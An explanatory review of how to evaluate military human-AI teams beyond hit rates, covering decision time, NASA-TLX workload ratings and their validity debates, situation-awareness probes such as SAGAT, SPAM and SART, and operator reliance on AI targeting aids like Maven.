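# Measuring human-AI teams in military operations beyond accuracy: workload, situation awareness, reliance, decision time and mission outcomes

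## Why a hit rate does not describe a human-AI team

A military human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that together produce a decision or an action. Often the AI is a decision-support system, software that recommends a target, an identification or a plan and leaves the decision to a person. The simplest way to grade such a team is to count its correct identifications. Researchers also measure how long a decision took, how hard the people worked, what they knew about the situation, how they handled the software's mistakes, and what the mission achieved. Many of the methods come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and several are decades older than the AI systems evaluators now apply them to.

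### A reviewer at a screen

In the US military's Maven Smart System, for example, computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Human analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then select a target, compare nearby strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch its effects, all in one interface. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long any one of them had.

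Analysts at CSIS believe that Maven can speed up targeting with no loss of rigor or judgment, but the figures they give are for volume, speed and staffing. GZERO Media (2026), summarizing the work of the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, describes an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical at first but came around, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged the targets. This is one person's experience, and it comes with no error rate. Even if every acceptance was correct, a count of correct identifications would not show whether the targeter had checked any of them.

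Witnesses raised the same problem before a congressional human rights commission in September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quoted Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that in many situations the person who approves a strike lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge the recommendation. Boardman and Butcher, writing for a NATO working group in 2019 and cited in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), concluded that meaningful control requires a person to have freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behavior. An evaluator can measure most of these conditions, but needs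 measures other than a hit rate to do so.

### Two teams with the same score

The hit rate is the share of real targets that a team identifies as targets. A team that calls every object a target scores 100 percent, so evaluators pair the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that the team calls targets.

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate together still leave a lot out, as an invented example shows. Two teams review the same 100 missile launchers and 100 trucks. Both use the same software, which labels 90 of the launchers and 90 of the trucks correctly and mislabels the other 20 vehicles. The accepting team approves every label. The checking team studies each image and overturns 16 of the 20 wrong labels, eight on launchers and eight on trucks, but it also overturns 16 correct labels, split the same way. Both teams finish with 90 hits and 10 false alarms.

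| Invented result | Accepting team | Checking team |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average time per vehicle | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 25 | 70 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong AI labels accepted | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct AI labels rejected | 0 of 180 | 16 of 180 |

Suppose the enemy disguises its trucks, and the software mislabels 40 of the 100 as launchers instead of 10. The accepting team's false-alarm rate rises to 40 percent. The checking team's rises to about 13 percent, if it still corrects wrong labels and changes correct ones at the same rates as before. Suppose instead that the launchers drive away after an hour. The accepting team finishes the whole batch in 17 minutes. The checking team needs two hours and 13 minutes, so more than half of its identifications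 come too late to use, and its operators are tired. The team a commander should prefer depends on what the enemy does and how much time there is, and the two rates don't show how either team would perform if these conditions changed.

Accuracy can mislead even researchers who study reliance on AI. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counted 16 studies that measured how people rely on advice by whether their final decisions were correct. Both invented teams would score 90 percent on that measure.

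### Five families of measures

The measures that would separate the two teams fall into five families.

| Family | What it records | When evaluators take it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | The interval from a stated starting event to a person's commitment to act or not to act | During the task, from logs or recordings | Behavior |
| Workload | The demand of the task relative to the person's capacity | Usually just after the task | Mostly self-report |
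| Situation awareness | What the person perceives, understands and expects to happen next | During the task, in a pause or while it runs | Behavior, when evaluators check answers against the facts; otherwise self-report |
| Reliance | Whether the person accepts or rejects AI advice, and whether the advice was right | At each recommendation | Behavior |
| Mission outcome | What the operation achieved and cost | At the end of the mission or later | Outcome |

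The best-known instrument for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on six dimensions of demand. The best-known one for situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the evaluator freezes a simulation, blanks the displays and questions the operator.

A single procedure can produce measures from two families. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), an alternative to SAGAT, the simulation keeps running, and the operator responds to a prompt by saying "ready" before receiving a question. The answer and the time taken to give it indicate situation awareness. The delay before the operator says "ready" is a measure of workload, because a busy person takes longer to respond.

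The table deliberately omits trust because it is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) note in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator who distrusts the software may still accept its labels because the queue is long.

### Person, process and result

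Workload and situation awareness describe a person. Measures of reliance, communication and coordination describe a process, the interaction between the person and the software. Mission outcomes and the hit rate both describe results, but the hit rate is narrower. Time to decision is both a result of one decision and a step in the process that produces the mission's result.

*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, gives the main reason to measure process even when the result is good. A pilot can take the right action with a completely wrong understanding of the situation, or understand the situation correctly and still do the wrong thing, for instance by misreading the rules of engagement. An outcome score cannot separate luck from skill, and a bad outcome does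 not show what went wrong. The crew may have missed the information, misread it, chosen a poor plan or carried out a good plan badly, and each failure needs a different fix. The study therefore recommends collecting both process and outcome measures.

Outcome scores also reflect a judgment about what matters. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), an experiment using a simulated reconnaissance mission, teams earned 10 points for each target they identified and 15 for each second left on the clock, and lost 400 if the human player was destroyed. By those weights, finishing a second earlier is worth more than finding another target, and losing the human player cancels out 40 targets. Other weights could rank the same teams differently. The experimenters also tested situation awareness every minute and recorded how targets were divided between the human and the software, which can help readers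 work out how a team reached its total.

### How two earlier frameworks sort the measures

Two reference works from the start of the decade tried to organize this subject. Both were written before Maven included large language models, so they are best read as groundwork.

The 2021 framework by Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, is meant for people who test military systems. It assesses the human, the machine and the team as a whole on capability (what the team brings to the mission), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what results). Situation awareness and workload fall under interaction, and timeliness, error rate and reliance under performance. The researchers warn that mission outcomes alone will not expose a team's vulnerabilities. A mission can succeed even when a person or machine performs below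 standard, and testers want to know whether the team is effective in general, beyond the task they observed.

In a 2022 study that deals largely with the needs of the US Air Force, a National Academies committee groups measures by a different principle. It separates individual cognitive process measures, such as workload and situation awareness, from teamwork measures and from measures of outcome performance. It also lists team efficiency and sustainability among the things to evaluate.

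The schemes classify the same measures differently, and newer work has not resolved the differences. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey, classes situation awareness as a property of the team, whereas the National Academies' committee treats it first as a property of the individual. The Institute for Defense Analyses counts reliance as performance, but Roth and her coauthors use process measures to cover whether operators knew to override bad advice. As a result, a heading such as "team performance" can cover different quantities in different studies, although the differences do not change what anyone records in a trial.

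Since then, work has moved toward testing people and software together. *Proposed Standard* (2025), a notice from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), describes a planned standard that would cover whether people detect the AI's errors and how its presence changes their own performance. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that tests of a model by itself are still necessary but measure something different from tests of a team. It lists time, resources and appropriate reliance (accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong) alongside accuracy.

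### Why individual scores do not add up to a team

The National Academies hold that a team's performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances," so measuring each member well and taking an average is not enough.

Averaging individual scores can hide what a team knows. If two operators each know the positions of six out of ten threats, their average is 60 percent. If both know the same six, neither knows where the other four are. If only two of the threats they know are the same, the team can act on all ten, provided that the operators talk to each other. Roth and colleagues therefore distinguish team situation awareness, which is the awareness of each member, from shared situation awareness, which is the overlap. Evaluators can estimate the overlap by comparing members' answers to the same questions. Averages can also hide an uneven workload. If one operator's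 workload is 90 and another's is 10, the average is a moderate 50, even though the first operator is dropping tasks.

The members of a human-AI team also change one another's behavior. The National Academies cite a 2018 experiment in which McNeese and colleagues found that an AI teammate was less forthcoming than human teammates. Over time the humans became less forthcoming too, and coordination suffered. Testing the humans alone would not have predicted this. The committee also notes that a human-AI team can perform worse than the same people without the AI.

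Some researchers object to the word "team". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues that it misleads designers and users, and prefers terms such as "supertools" that present the person as in charge. The committee kept the word, reasoning that people and AI systems can depend on each other in a shared task without being equals. Wojton and colleagues apply a stricter test: a machine is a teammate only if it pursues the same goal, affects the situation and coordinates its actions with others. A detector that only draws yellow boxes would probably fail this test and count as a tool. But the reviewer's decision still depends on the boxes, so the measurement problem remains whether the detector is called a tool or a teammate.

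### What makes a measure good

Measures also need to be tested for construct validity and predictive validity. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what its users say it captures. Heart rate, for example, rises with workload, but Roth and colleagues point out that it may also reflect stress, fatigue or general arousal. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts what people use it to predict, such as whether crews who report overload in a simulator are more likely to miss threats on operations. A measure can have either kind of validity without the other. For example, heart rate might predict errors fairly well and still be a poor measure of workload.

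A measure's sensitivity is its ability to detect small differences. In SUMIT, an Army research program on managing several unmanned aircraft, expert observers saw participants overlook a threat crossing a sensor's view, a chat message that a friendly asset was under fire, and a new threat icon on the map. SPAM and a self-rating questionnaire, which the experimenters used to measure situation awareness, did not detect these lapses.

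A measure is reliable, in the statistical sense, if it gives the same result each time it is applied to the same thing. This is different from the AI's dependability and from the operator's reliance on it. A reliable measure is not necessarily valid. If an operator rates every mission 50, the ratings are perfectly consistent but give the evaluator no information.

Intrusiveness is the extent to which measuring disturbs the task. A question in the middle of a mission can distract the operator, add to the workload and delay the next decision, so when an evaluator collects several types of measure at once, one may distort another. This is one argument for giving questionnaires after the mission. Roth and colleagues do not consider objective measures automatically better, because self-reports have in many cases proved highly reliable and do not interrupt the task.

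By 2022, according to a National Academies committee, researchers had extensively studied and validated measures of workload and situation awareness in work with conventional automation. But scales for trust, for people's mental models of an AI system and for the quality of its explanations were appearing faster than researchers were checking them, and the committee asked researchers to agree on a common set.

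## Workload ratings: what validation studies of the NASA-TLX show

Researchers usually measure workload by asking the person who did the task. Most now use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988 in *Development of NASA-TLX*. They designed it for pilots of automated aircraft, but its use has since spread to hospitals, control rooms and software laboratories. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of its use in human-computer interaction, reports that it has been cited more than 19,000 times.

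### From six ratings to one score

After a task, the operator rates six dimensions from 0 to 100, usually by marking a line with 20 equal steps. Three describe the task (mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand, or time pressure), and three describe how the operator coped (performance, effort and frustration). Five of the lines run from low to high, but performance runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, so that a higher number always adds to the workload score.

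In the second step of the original method, the operator goes through all 15 possible pairs of dimensions and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times it is picked, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The evaluator multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the products and divides by 15. Many evaluators skip the comparisons and take the plain mean of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX.

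| Dimension | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 980 |

The raw score here is 300 ÷ 6, or 50, and the weighted score is 980 ÷ 15, or 65.3. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports a similar gap in an online survey of seven volunteers, who completed the full procedure after reading a chart. Their weighted average was 65.29, and the raw average of the same ratings was 51.81.

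*Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) shows that an operator who answers the 15 pairs consistently, so that if A beats B and B beats C then A also beats C, always ends up with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top dimension gets a third of the total weight, however dominant it is. An operator who thinks two dimensions matter equally can express this only by contradicting an earlier answer. The bottom dimension gets no weight at all. In the example above, raising the physical demand rating from 10 to 100 would therefore leave the weighted score at 65.3, while the raw score would rise from 50 to 65.

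Virtanen and colleagues recommend other weighting methods. In one, called Swing, the operator gives the most important dimension 100 points and each of the others anything from 0 to 100, with ties allowed. They accept the raw mean only where the dimensions matter about equally. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted versions and found the raw score more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others. She concluded that "it seems you can take your pick." In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's survey, the median time to fill in the form was 156 seconds with the pairwise comparisons and 81 without, and median frustration with the form itself was 70 with them and 40 without.

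### Small changes to the form

The questionnaire's layout also affects the ratings. *Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper, warns that the questionnaire has no standard visual design and no standard rule for rounding the marks people make, and that these inconsistencies may bias results. In *Tipping the Scales*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, Taylor (2026) found that response format and rounding both significantly changed the distribution of ratings. Taylor also found that the reversed performance line confuses people into marking it wrongly. A crew member who felt very successful but marked 90 instead of 10 would raise the raw score by about 13 points.

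Readers often can't tell which version of the NASA-TLX a published study used. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. Only five reported whether participants had answered on paper, on a computer or in some other way. Fourteen described altered response scales, and 20 compared the separate dimensions without calculating an overall score. If two trials at different bases use different versions of the form, a drop of five or ten points between them may have nothing to do with the crews.

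### Whether the six ratings measure one thing

A single workload score makes most sense if the six ratings reflect one underlying quantity. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, an entry in an expert-reviewed catalog of scales for human-robot interaction research, credits the original scale with five of 13 good practices in scale development. The missing items include factor analysis and any figure for reliability.

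Later studies give mixed evidence on whether the NASA-TLX's six items can be combined into a single score. Babaei and colleagues obtained a Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how closely a questionnaire's items move together, of 0.74, just above the usual minimum of 0.7. But items can move together fairly well and still form more than one group. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, noted that earlier factor analyses had cast doubt on the single score. They replaced frustration with a rating of emotional demand, and performance with a rating of how demanding it was to monitor performance. The new set fitted better, though physical demand still seemed a candidate for removal. Hernandez, Roll and colleagues (2022) had 51 people with diabetes rate the workload of each whole day for two weeks, and neither the six-item scale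 nor a four-item version formed a single dimension. That result may not apply to ratings of a single mission.

*Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) analyzes the largest set of military data, with ratings from 711 simulated air combat missions flown by 20 F/A-18 pilots. Mental demand, temporal demand and frustration rose and fell together. Performance and effort also rose and fell together, but almost independently of the other three. Physical demand averaged only 14 out of 100 and contributed little, as expected in a simulator that does not move.

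Mansikka and Virtanen conclude that pilots could rate five dimensions, or just mental demand, temporal demand and frustration when time is short. The mean of those three correlated at 0.83 with the raw six-item score, and the mean of five at 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because the six-item score includes the same ratings, and a mean of five of the six is almost certain to track the mean of all six. The researchers say that the short version still needs testing against independent measures. The paper's text also names mental demand and effort as the highest-rated dimensions, but its table of averages puts frustration first, at 54.7, and effort fifth, at 41.1. The three-item version includes frustration but not effort, so this discrepancy should be resolved before pilots use a shortened scale.

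### The objection to adding ratings up

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to the index's arithmetic. Taking an average assumes an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, as on a thermometer. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so 80 is more than 60 but nobody knows by how much.

Suppose an operator rates two displays on two dimensions. Display A gets 80 and 30, an average of 55, and display B gets 60 and 60, an average of 60, so B seems to impose more workload. If the top of the scale is stretched so that the 80 becomes 95 and the other ratings stay the same, the order of the ratings doesn't change, but A now has the higher average, 62.5 to 60. If the ratings carry only an order, both sets of numbers represent them equally well, so the operator's ratings can't settle which display has the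 higher average.

Bolton and colleagues tested the NASA-TLX's level of measurement and found that analysts can usually treat each of its six dimensions as an interval scale for groups of people, but only as an ordinal scale for an individual. They also found that combining the dimensions into one score, weighted or raw, is mathematically meaningless, so they recommend analyzing the dimensions separately. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo point out that making six comparisons raises the chance of a false finding, so the evaluator has to set a stricter threshold for each.

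Defenders of the scale reply that a measure can be useful without meeting this standard. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* treats workload as a concept meant for prediction, whether or not it corresponds to anything real inside the operator. On that view, the scale is useful if scores rise when tasks get harder, and they often do. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) summarizes four simulation studies, in settings including nuclear plant control and unmanned vehicles. In all four, the harder conditions raised the ratings.

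This is a good defense of the scale for large, simple changes in difficulty, where most of the ratings rise together and no reasonable rescaling of them would reverse the result. It's weaker when new software makes one part of the job easier and another harder. The total then depends on how many points of frustration an evaluator equates with one point of mental demand, which the scale's defenders don't address.

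### Easy and hard tasks in two experiments

*Comparison of NASA-TLX scale, Modified Cooper-Harper scale and mean inter-beat interval* (Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris, 2018) is the most relevant test of whether the ratings track difficulty. In the study, 27 Finnish Air Force pilots each flew eight instrument approaches in an F/A-18 simulator. The starting distance ranged from 15 nautical miles down to eight, which cut the time available from 6 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 27 seconds. Every approach contained the same 20 interruptions, such as cockpit warnings and radio calls. The researchers picked out each pilot's best, middle and worst approach by flying accuracy and compared three measures of workload. The modified Cooper-Harper scale in the table below is a questionnaire that yields a single rating.

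| Average | At rest | Best approach | Middle approach | Worst approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, sum of six ratings | – | 14.9 | 33.5 | 39.0 |
| Modified Cooper-Harper rating | – | 2.4 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Time between heartbeats, milliseconds | 852 | 730 | 683 | 678 |

(The NASA-TLX figures are sums of raw ratings on a shorter scale, so they aren't comparable with scores out of 100.)

Both questionnaires distinguished all three groups of approaches. The heartbeat measure distinguished the best approaches from the rest, but not the middle ones from the worst. The two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.90, but neither correlated with the heartbeat measure.

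This is encouraging for the NASA-TLX, with one large reservation: a pilot who has just flown badly may decide that the approach must have been hard. Because the researchers sorted the approaches by how well the pilots flew them, such judgments could account for some of the difference in ratings. Mansikka and colleagues raise this possibility, and self-ratings of situation awareness are open to the same doubt. One of the six NASA-TLX ratings is of performance itself, but that rating can't explain the whole result, since ratings of mental demand and time pressure also rose between the middle and worst approaches.

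Babaei and colleagues got a much less favorable result. They had 98 people type sentences with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn. The lights moved on every second for one group of participants and every half second for the other. The average raw score was higher for the slow version (52) than for the fast one (48), the opposite of what was expected, though the difference was not statistically significant. Scores also correlated at only 0.23 with those from the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, a newer instrument on which people rate their use of 17 specific capacities, such as short-term memory.

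Babaei and colleagues conclude that the scale may not be sensitive enough for this kind of work. The experiment is a harsh test, however, because each participant saw only one speed and had nothing to compare it with. The fast version was also harder only in that people let more lights go by for each character, about 11.8 against 5.6 in the slow version, and those lights moved twice as fast. By those averages, a character took 5.9 seconds in the fast version and 5.6 in the slow one, and people typing at almost the same speed may not have felt more loaded.

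The pilots, by contrast, rated eight versions of one task and could compare each with the one before. Matthews and colleagues also see signs that ratings agree better with other measures when researchers compare one person's scores across conditions than when they compare different people. So the scale seems more trustworthy when the same crews work with and without an AI aid than when one squadron has the aid and another doesn't.

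### When workload and performance move apart

Workload and performance often fail to move together as expected, which researchers call dissociation. Matthews and colleagues list ten comparisons between NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks, from samples of 101 to 342 people. Higher workload went with significantly worse performance in only four of them. Among 150 people supervising a simulated unmanned ground vehicle, those who reported more workload were slightly worse at noticing changes on a display (a correlation of -0.23) but no worse at spotting threats (-0.02).

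Spare capacity explains some of this. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, describe two pilots who fly equally well, one with plenty of attention left over and one close to the limit. Their performance differs only when the task gets harder. The best argument for measuring workload is that it can reveal a risk of failure before the failure happens.

In three of the ten comparisons, all of them long watch-keeping tasks, people who reported more effort performed better. Because reported effort raises the NASA-TLX score, a crew that works hard and succeeds can look worse on the scale than one that makes little effort. Trying harder can also make no difference to performance. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), a review for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, distinguishes tasks limited by a person's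 resources from tasks limited by the data. Concentrating doesn't help anyone read a blurred letter on an eye chart, and presumably it doesn't help them identify a vehicle that covers four pixels of a drone image.

Low workload warrants at least as much suspicion as high workload. Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris (2019), in *Dissociation Between Mental Workload, Performance, and Task Awareness in Pilots*, tested pilots in simulated air combat and used heart measures to assess workload. When pilots poorly understood the tactical goals, low workload and low performance occurred together. Harris and colleagues explain that people work as hard as they think they need to, and these pilots did not know they should work harder. A pilot may also stop trying because a task has become hopeless. In the instrument approaches, effort ratings did not rise significantly between the middle approaches and the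 worst.

Crews with an AI aid can also become underworked because they stop checking its output. The invented accepting team, which approved every label the software produced, rated its workload at 25 out of 100. The team could have given that rating honestly, since it had very little to do once it stopped checking.

### Secondary tasks and body sensors

Evaluators can test whether a crew has spare attention by adding a small second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and timing the responses. Slow responses suggest that the main task is using most of the person's capacity. The delay before an operator says "ready" in SPAM works the same way. Matthews and colleagues note that such probes can reveal strain while performance on the main task still looks steady. Response time also has a true zero and equal units, so it supports arithmetic that is questionable for NASA-TLX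 ratings.

But the second task itself adds workload. Vogl and colleagues explain that when two tasks both depend on the operator's limited resources, performance on both suffers. Multiple resource theory holds that people have several partly separate pools of attention, so a spoken probe should compete less with a visual task than a visual probe would. A crew could therefore answer spoken probes promptly while falling behind on a crowded screen.

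Sensors can record heart rate, eye movements, sweating or brain activity continuously without interrupting the task. An evaluator can therefore see when strain rose, whereas a questionnaire after the mission gives one number for the whole period. But the body reacts to much besides workload. Roth and colleagues' warning that heart rate also reflects stress and fatigue applies to most of these signals. Harris and colleagues add movement, talking and breathing, and changes in body temperature. Mansikka and colleagues report that high G-loads, cockpit heat and direct sunlight in a real fighter can all produce responses that look like mental workload. Pupil size also changes with the light and with the distance to whatever the pilot is looking at.

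Heart measures are the easiest to collect, but they still require a lot of care. Harris and colleagues advise recording each person at rest first, matching the trace to a log of events and inspecting it to remove errors. Heart rate variability, the change in the interval from one beat to the next, is meaningful only when recorded for at least three minutes, so it can't show the workload of a single decision that takes ten seconds, such as an analyst approving a target. Heart measures also detect only fairly large differences in workload.

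Sensors can't supply a true value against which to check the ratings, because they don't agree with one another well enough. In an experiment by Matthews and colleagues, the readings from five types of sensor were largely independent of each other and of the ratings. In other studies, heart rate variability, which is supposed to fall as workload rises, went up with some kinds of demand and down with others. A sensor that tracks workload in one job needs checking again before anyone uses it in another.

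### Comparing crews with and without an AI aid

Suppose crews give an average raw score of 62 when they work without an AI aid and 50 when they work with one. If the same crews did both, in varying order, on equally difficult missions and with the same form, the evaluator can say that they found the aided missions less demanding. If they also performed equally well in both, the lower workload is a fair reason to prefer the aid, at least for missions like those in the trial. These conclusions depend heavily on crews rating their workload candidly. The Finnish pilots had no reason to fear the consequences of a high rating, but Mansikka and colleagues warn that ratings become unreliable when evaluators use them to judge or select personnel.

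The evaluator can't say that the aid cut workload by 19 percent. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so 12 points near the end of the scale would represent a bigger change than 12 points in the middle. The evaluator also can't conclude from a score of 50 that the crews were within safe limits, because there is no agreed score at which a crew is overloaded. One review cited by Babaei and colleagues found an average of 42 across 556 papers, and another found scores from 6 to 88, depending on the task, the operators and the stress they were under. People who did nothing but wait scored 12 and 15.

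The drop from 62 to 50 also doesn't show what the crews did with the effort they saved. They may have had more attention for the rest of the battle, which a secondary task could confirm. Or they may have stopped examining the software's advice. To check for this, the evaluator needs to know how often they accepted wrong advice. Some simulations combine workload and performance into one score, which makes these possibilities harder to tell apart.

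A finding of no difference is just as ambiguous. Suppose the ratings in the worked example, which give a raw score of 50, came from a crew working without an aid. With the aid, mental demand falls from 80 to 50 and effort from 60 to 40, but frustration rises from 40 to 90 because the software keeps raising false alarms. The other three ratings stay the same, so the raw score is still 50.

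## Situation-awareness probes: what the meta-analyses show

Evaluators can test whether a crew with an AI aid is still following the battle by asking the crew questions, called probes, about the situation and checking the answers against the facts. Researchers have argued for decades over whether probes disturb the task and how well the answers predict performance.

### Endsley's three levels

Most probes are based on a three-level model by Mica Endsley, the human-factors researcher who devised SAGAT. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in the environment, level 2 is understanding what they mean for the task, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. An air-defense operator might notice that an aircraft is descending through 20,000 feet (level 1), realize that it has left the civilian air corridor and turned toward the base (level 2), and expect it to be within missile range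 in two minutes (level 3). An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by reading the altitude correctly but mistaking the aircraft for an airliner on approach.

Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, stress that situation awareness means knowing what is critical to the task, not everything. An evaluator therefore has to work out what is critical before writing any questions.

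### How SAGAT works

The evaluator begins with a goal-directed task analysis, which usually means structured interviews with people who know the job. One of an air-defense operator's goals might be to protect a base without shooting down friendly aircraft. To do that, the operator has to decide whether each aircraft is hostile, which takes information at all three levels: its altitude, speed and transponder signal; whether these fit a known flight plan; and when it will come into range. Each item can become a query. An AI aid adds more items, because the operator also needs to know what the software is doing.

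An evaluator might write the following three queries for this operator. Each appears beside a blank map, with one aircraft's position marked for the first two queries.

| Level | Query | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | What is this aircraft's altitude? | Correct if within 1,000 feet of the simulator's value |
| 2, comprehension | What does the AI's current label for this aircraft rest on: radar, transponder, both, or old data? | Correct if it matches the AI's log |
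| 3, projection | If no aircraft changes course, where is the one that will come within range of the base first? | Correct if it matches the simulator's calculation |

Evaluators have to score answers about the battle itself against the simulator's data, not the AI's output. If the AI labels an airliner as a bomber, an operator who answers "bomber" knows what the AI is reporting but is wrong about the aircraft. The evaluator can ask about the label and the aircraft separately, and an operator who gives different answers has noticed the error.

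*Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), a collection of conference papers, includes Endsley's instructions for SAGAT. The evaluator freezes the simulation at random moments, without warning, and blanks every display. No freeze comes in the first three to five minutes, while operators are still building up a picture of the situation, and no two come within a minute of each other. All the operators answer the questions at the same time, without talking. After a set period, such as two minutes, the simulation resumes whether or not everyone has finished. Operators practice on three to five freezes beforehand.

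Each freeze uses a random selection from the full set of queries. If the evaluator asked only about the AI, operators would learn to watch the AI and neglect everything else, and this shift in attention would look like improved awareness.

The simulator records the true values at the moment of each freeze, and an expert with access to all the information supplies any answers the computer can't. An answer is correct if it falls within a tolerance band, for instance within 10 miles per hour of an aircraft's true speed. Operators should guess when they are unsure, because a blank counts as wrong. The evaluator then calculates the share of correct answers to each query under each test condition.

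This takes a lot of data. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per query for each design were adequate when the same people try every design. If each freeze draws 10 queries from a set of 40, any one query comes up in a quarter of the freezes, so getting 30 answers to it from a single operator would take 120 freezes. With four operators answering at each freeze and three freezes per mission, it would take 10 missions for each design. Even 60 answers are enough to detect only large differences. If operators get 42 out of 60 right without an AI aid and 48 out of 60 with it, the gain of 10 percentage points could easily be chance.

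A percentage score can also overstate the situation awareness of an operator who habitually gives the same answer. If two aircraft out of ten have changed course, someone who says "no change" every time scores 80 percent. Collier and Follesø, who adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms, addressed this in their paper in the 1995 proceedings. They ask operators about trends, such as whether the level in a vessel is rising, steady or falling, and score each answer as a hit, miss, false alarm or correct rejection. From these counts they calculate how well the operator detects change, separately from any bias toward one answer. The same method would suit queries about whether the AI has changed a label.

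A low score can reflect missing information as well as inattention. Richard Pew, another contributor to the proceedings, distinguished ideal awareness, which matches reality perfectly, from attainable awareness, the best that a perfect observer could achieve with the information available. SAGAT compares operators with the ideal. If the AI aid never displays which data its labels are based on, every operator will do badly on the second query in the table. The remedy is a better display, because training can't supply the missing information.

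### SPAM and SART

In SPAM, which Francis Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, the displays stay visible. The main score is how quickly the operator answers correctly after accepting the question. The idea is that skilled operators don't memorize everything on the screen but know where to look. An operator who finds an aircraft's altitude in two seconds does well on SPAM but may fail the same question in SAGAT.

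SPAM lets operators choose when to accept a question, which biases the sample. An operator busy with an incoming raid may not say "ready" until it is over, so the answer reflects awareness in a calmer moment. Operators can also trade speed for accuracy by double-checking the display before they answer.

For the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate three things after the mission: how much demand the situation placed on their attention, how much attention they had to supply, and how well they understood what was going on. They answer no factual questions. The combined score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply. On seven-point scales, an operator who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 gets 5 − (6 − 4), or 3. If an AI aid cuts demand to 3 and the other ratings stay the same, the score doubles to 5 − (3 − 4), or 6, even though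 the operator reports no better understanding.

For this reason critics say that SART largely measures workload. Green and colleagues report that it predicts mission performance significantly but weakly, and does not predict scores on factual queries. Self-ratings seem to reflect how confident people are in their awareness. That is still useful, particularly when compared with their accuracy, because an operator who is wrong has no reason to check again unless they are unsure. The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA), a variant of SAGAT, measures both confidence and accuracy by having operators answer a question and then state how sure they are.

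### Endsley's case for SAGAT

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covered 243 studies and compared SAGAT, SPAM and real-time probes. Real-time probes are questions put to operators during the task, sometimes by someone playing a part in the scenario. Endsley calculated each method's sensitivity, meaning how often it detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as one between two displays or between experts and novices. Sensitivity was 94 percent for SAGAT, 73 percent for real-time probes and 64 percent for SPAM. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well.

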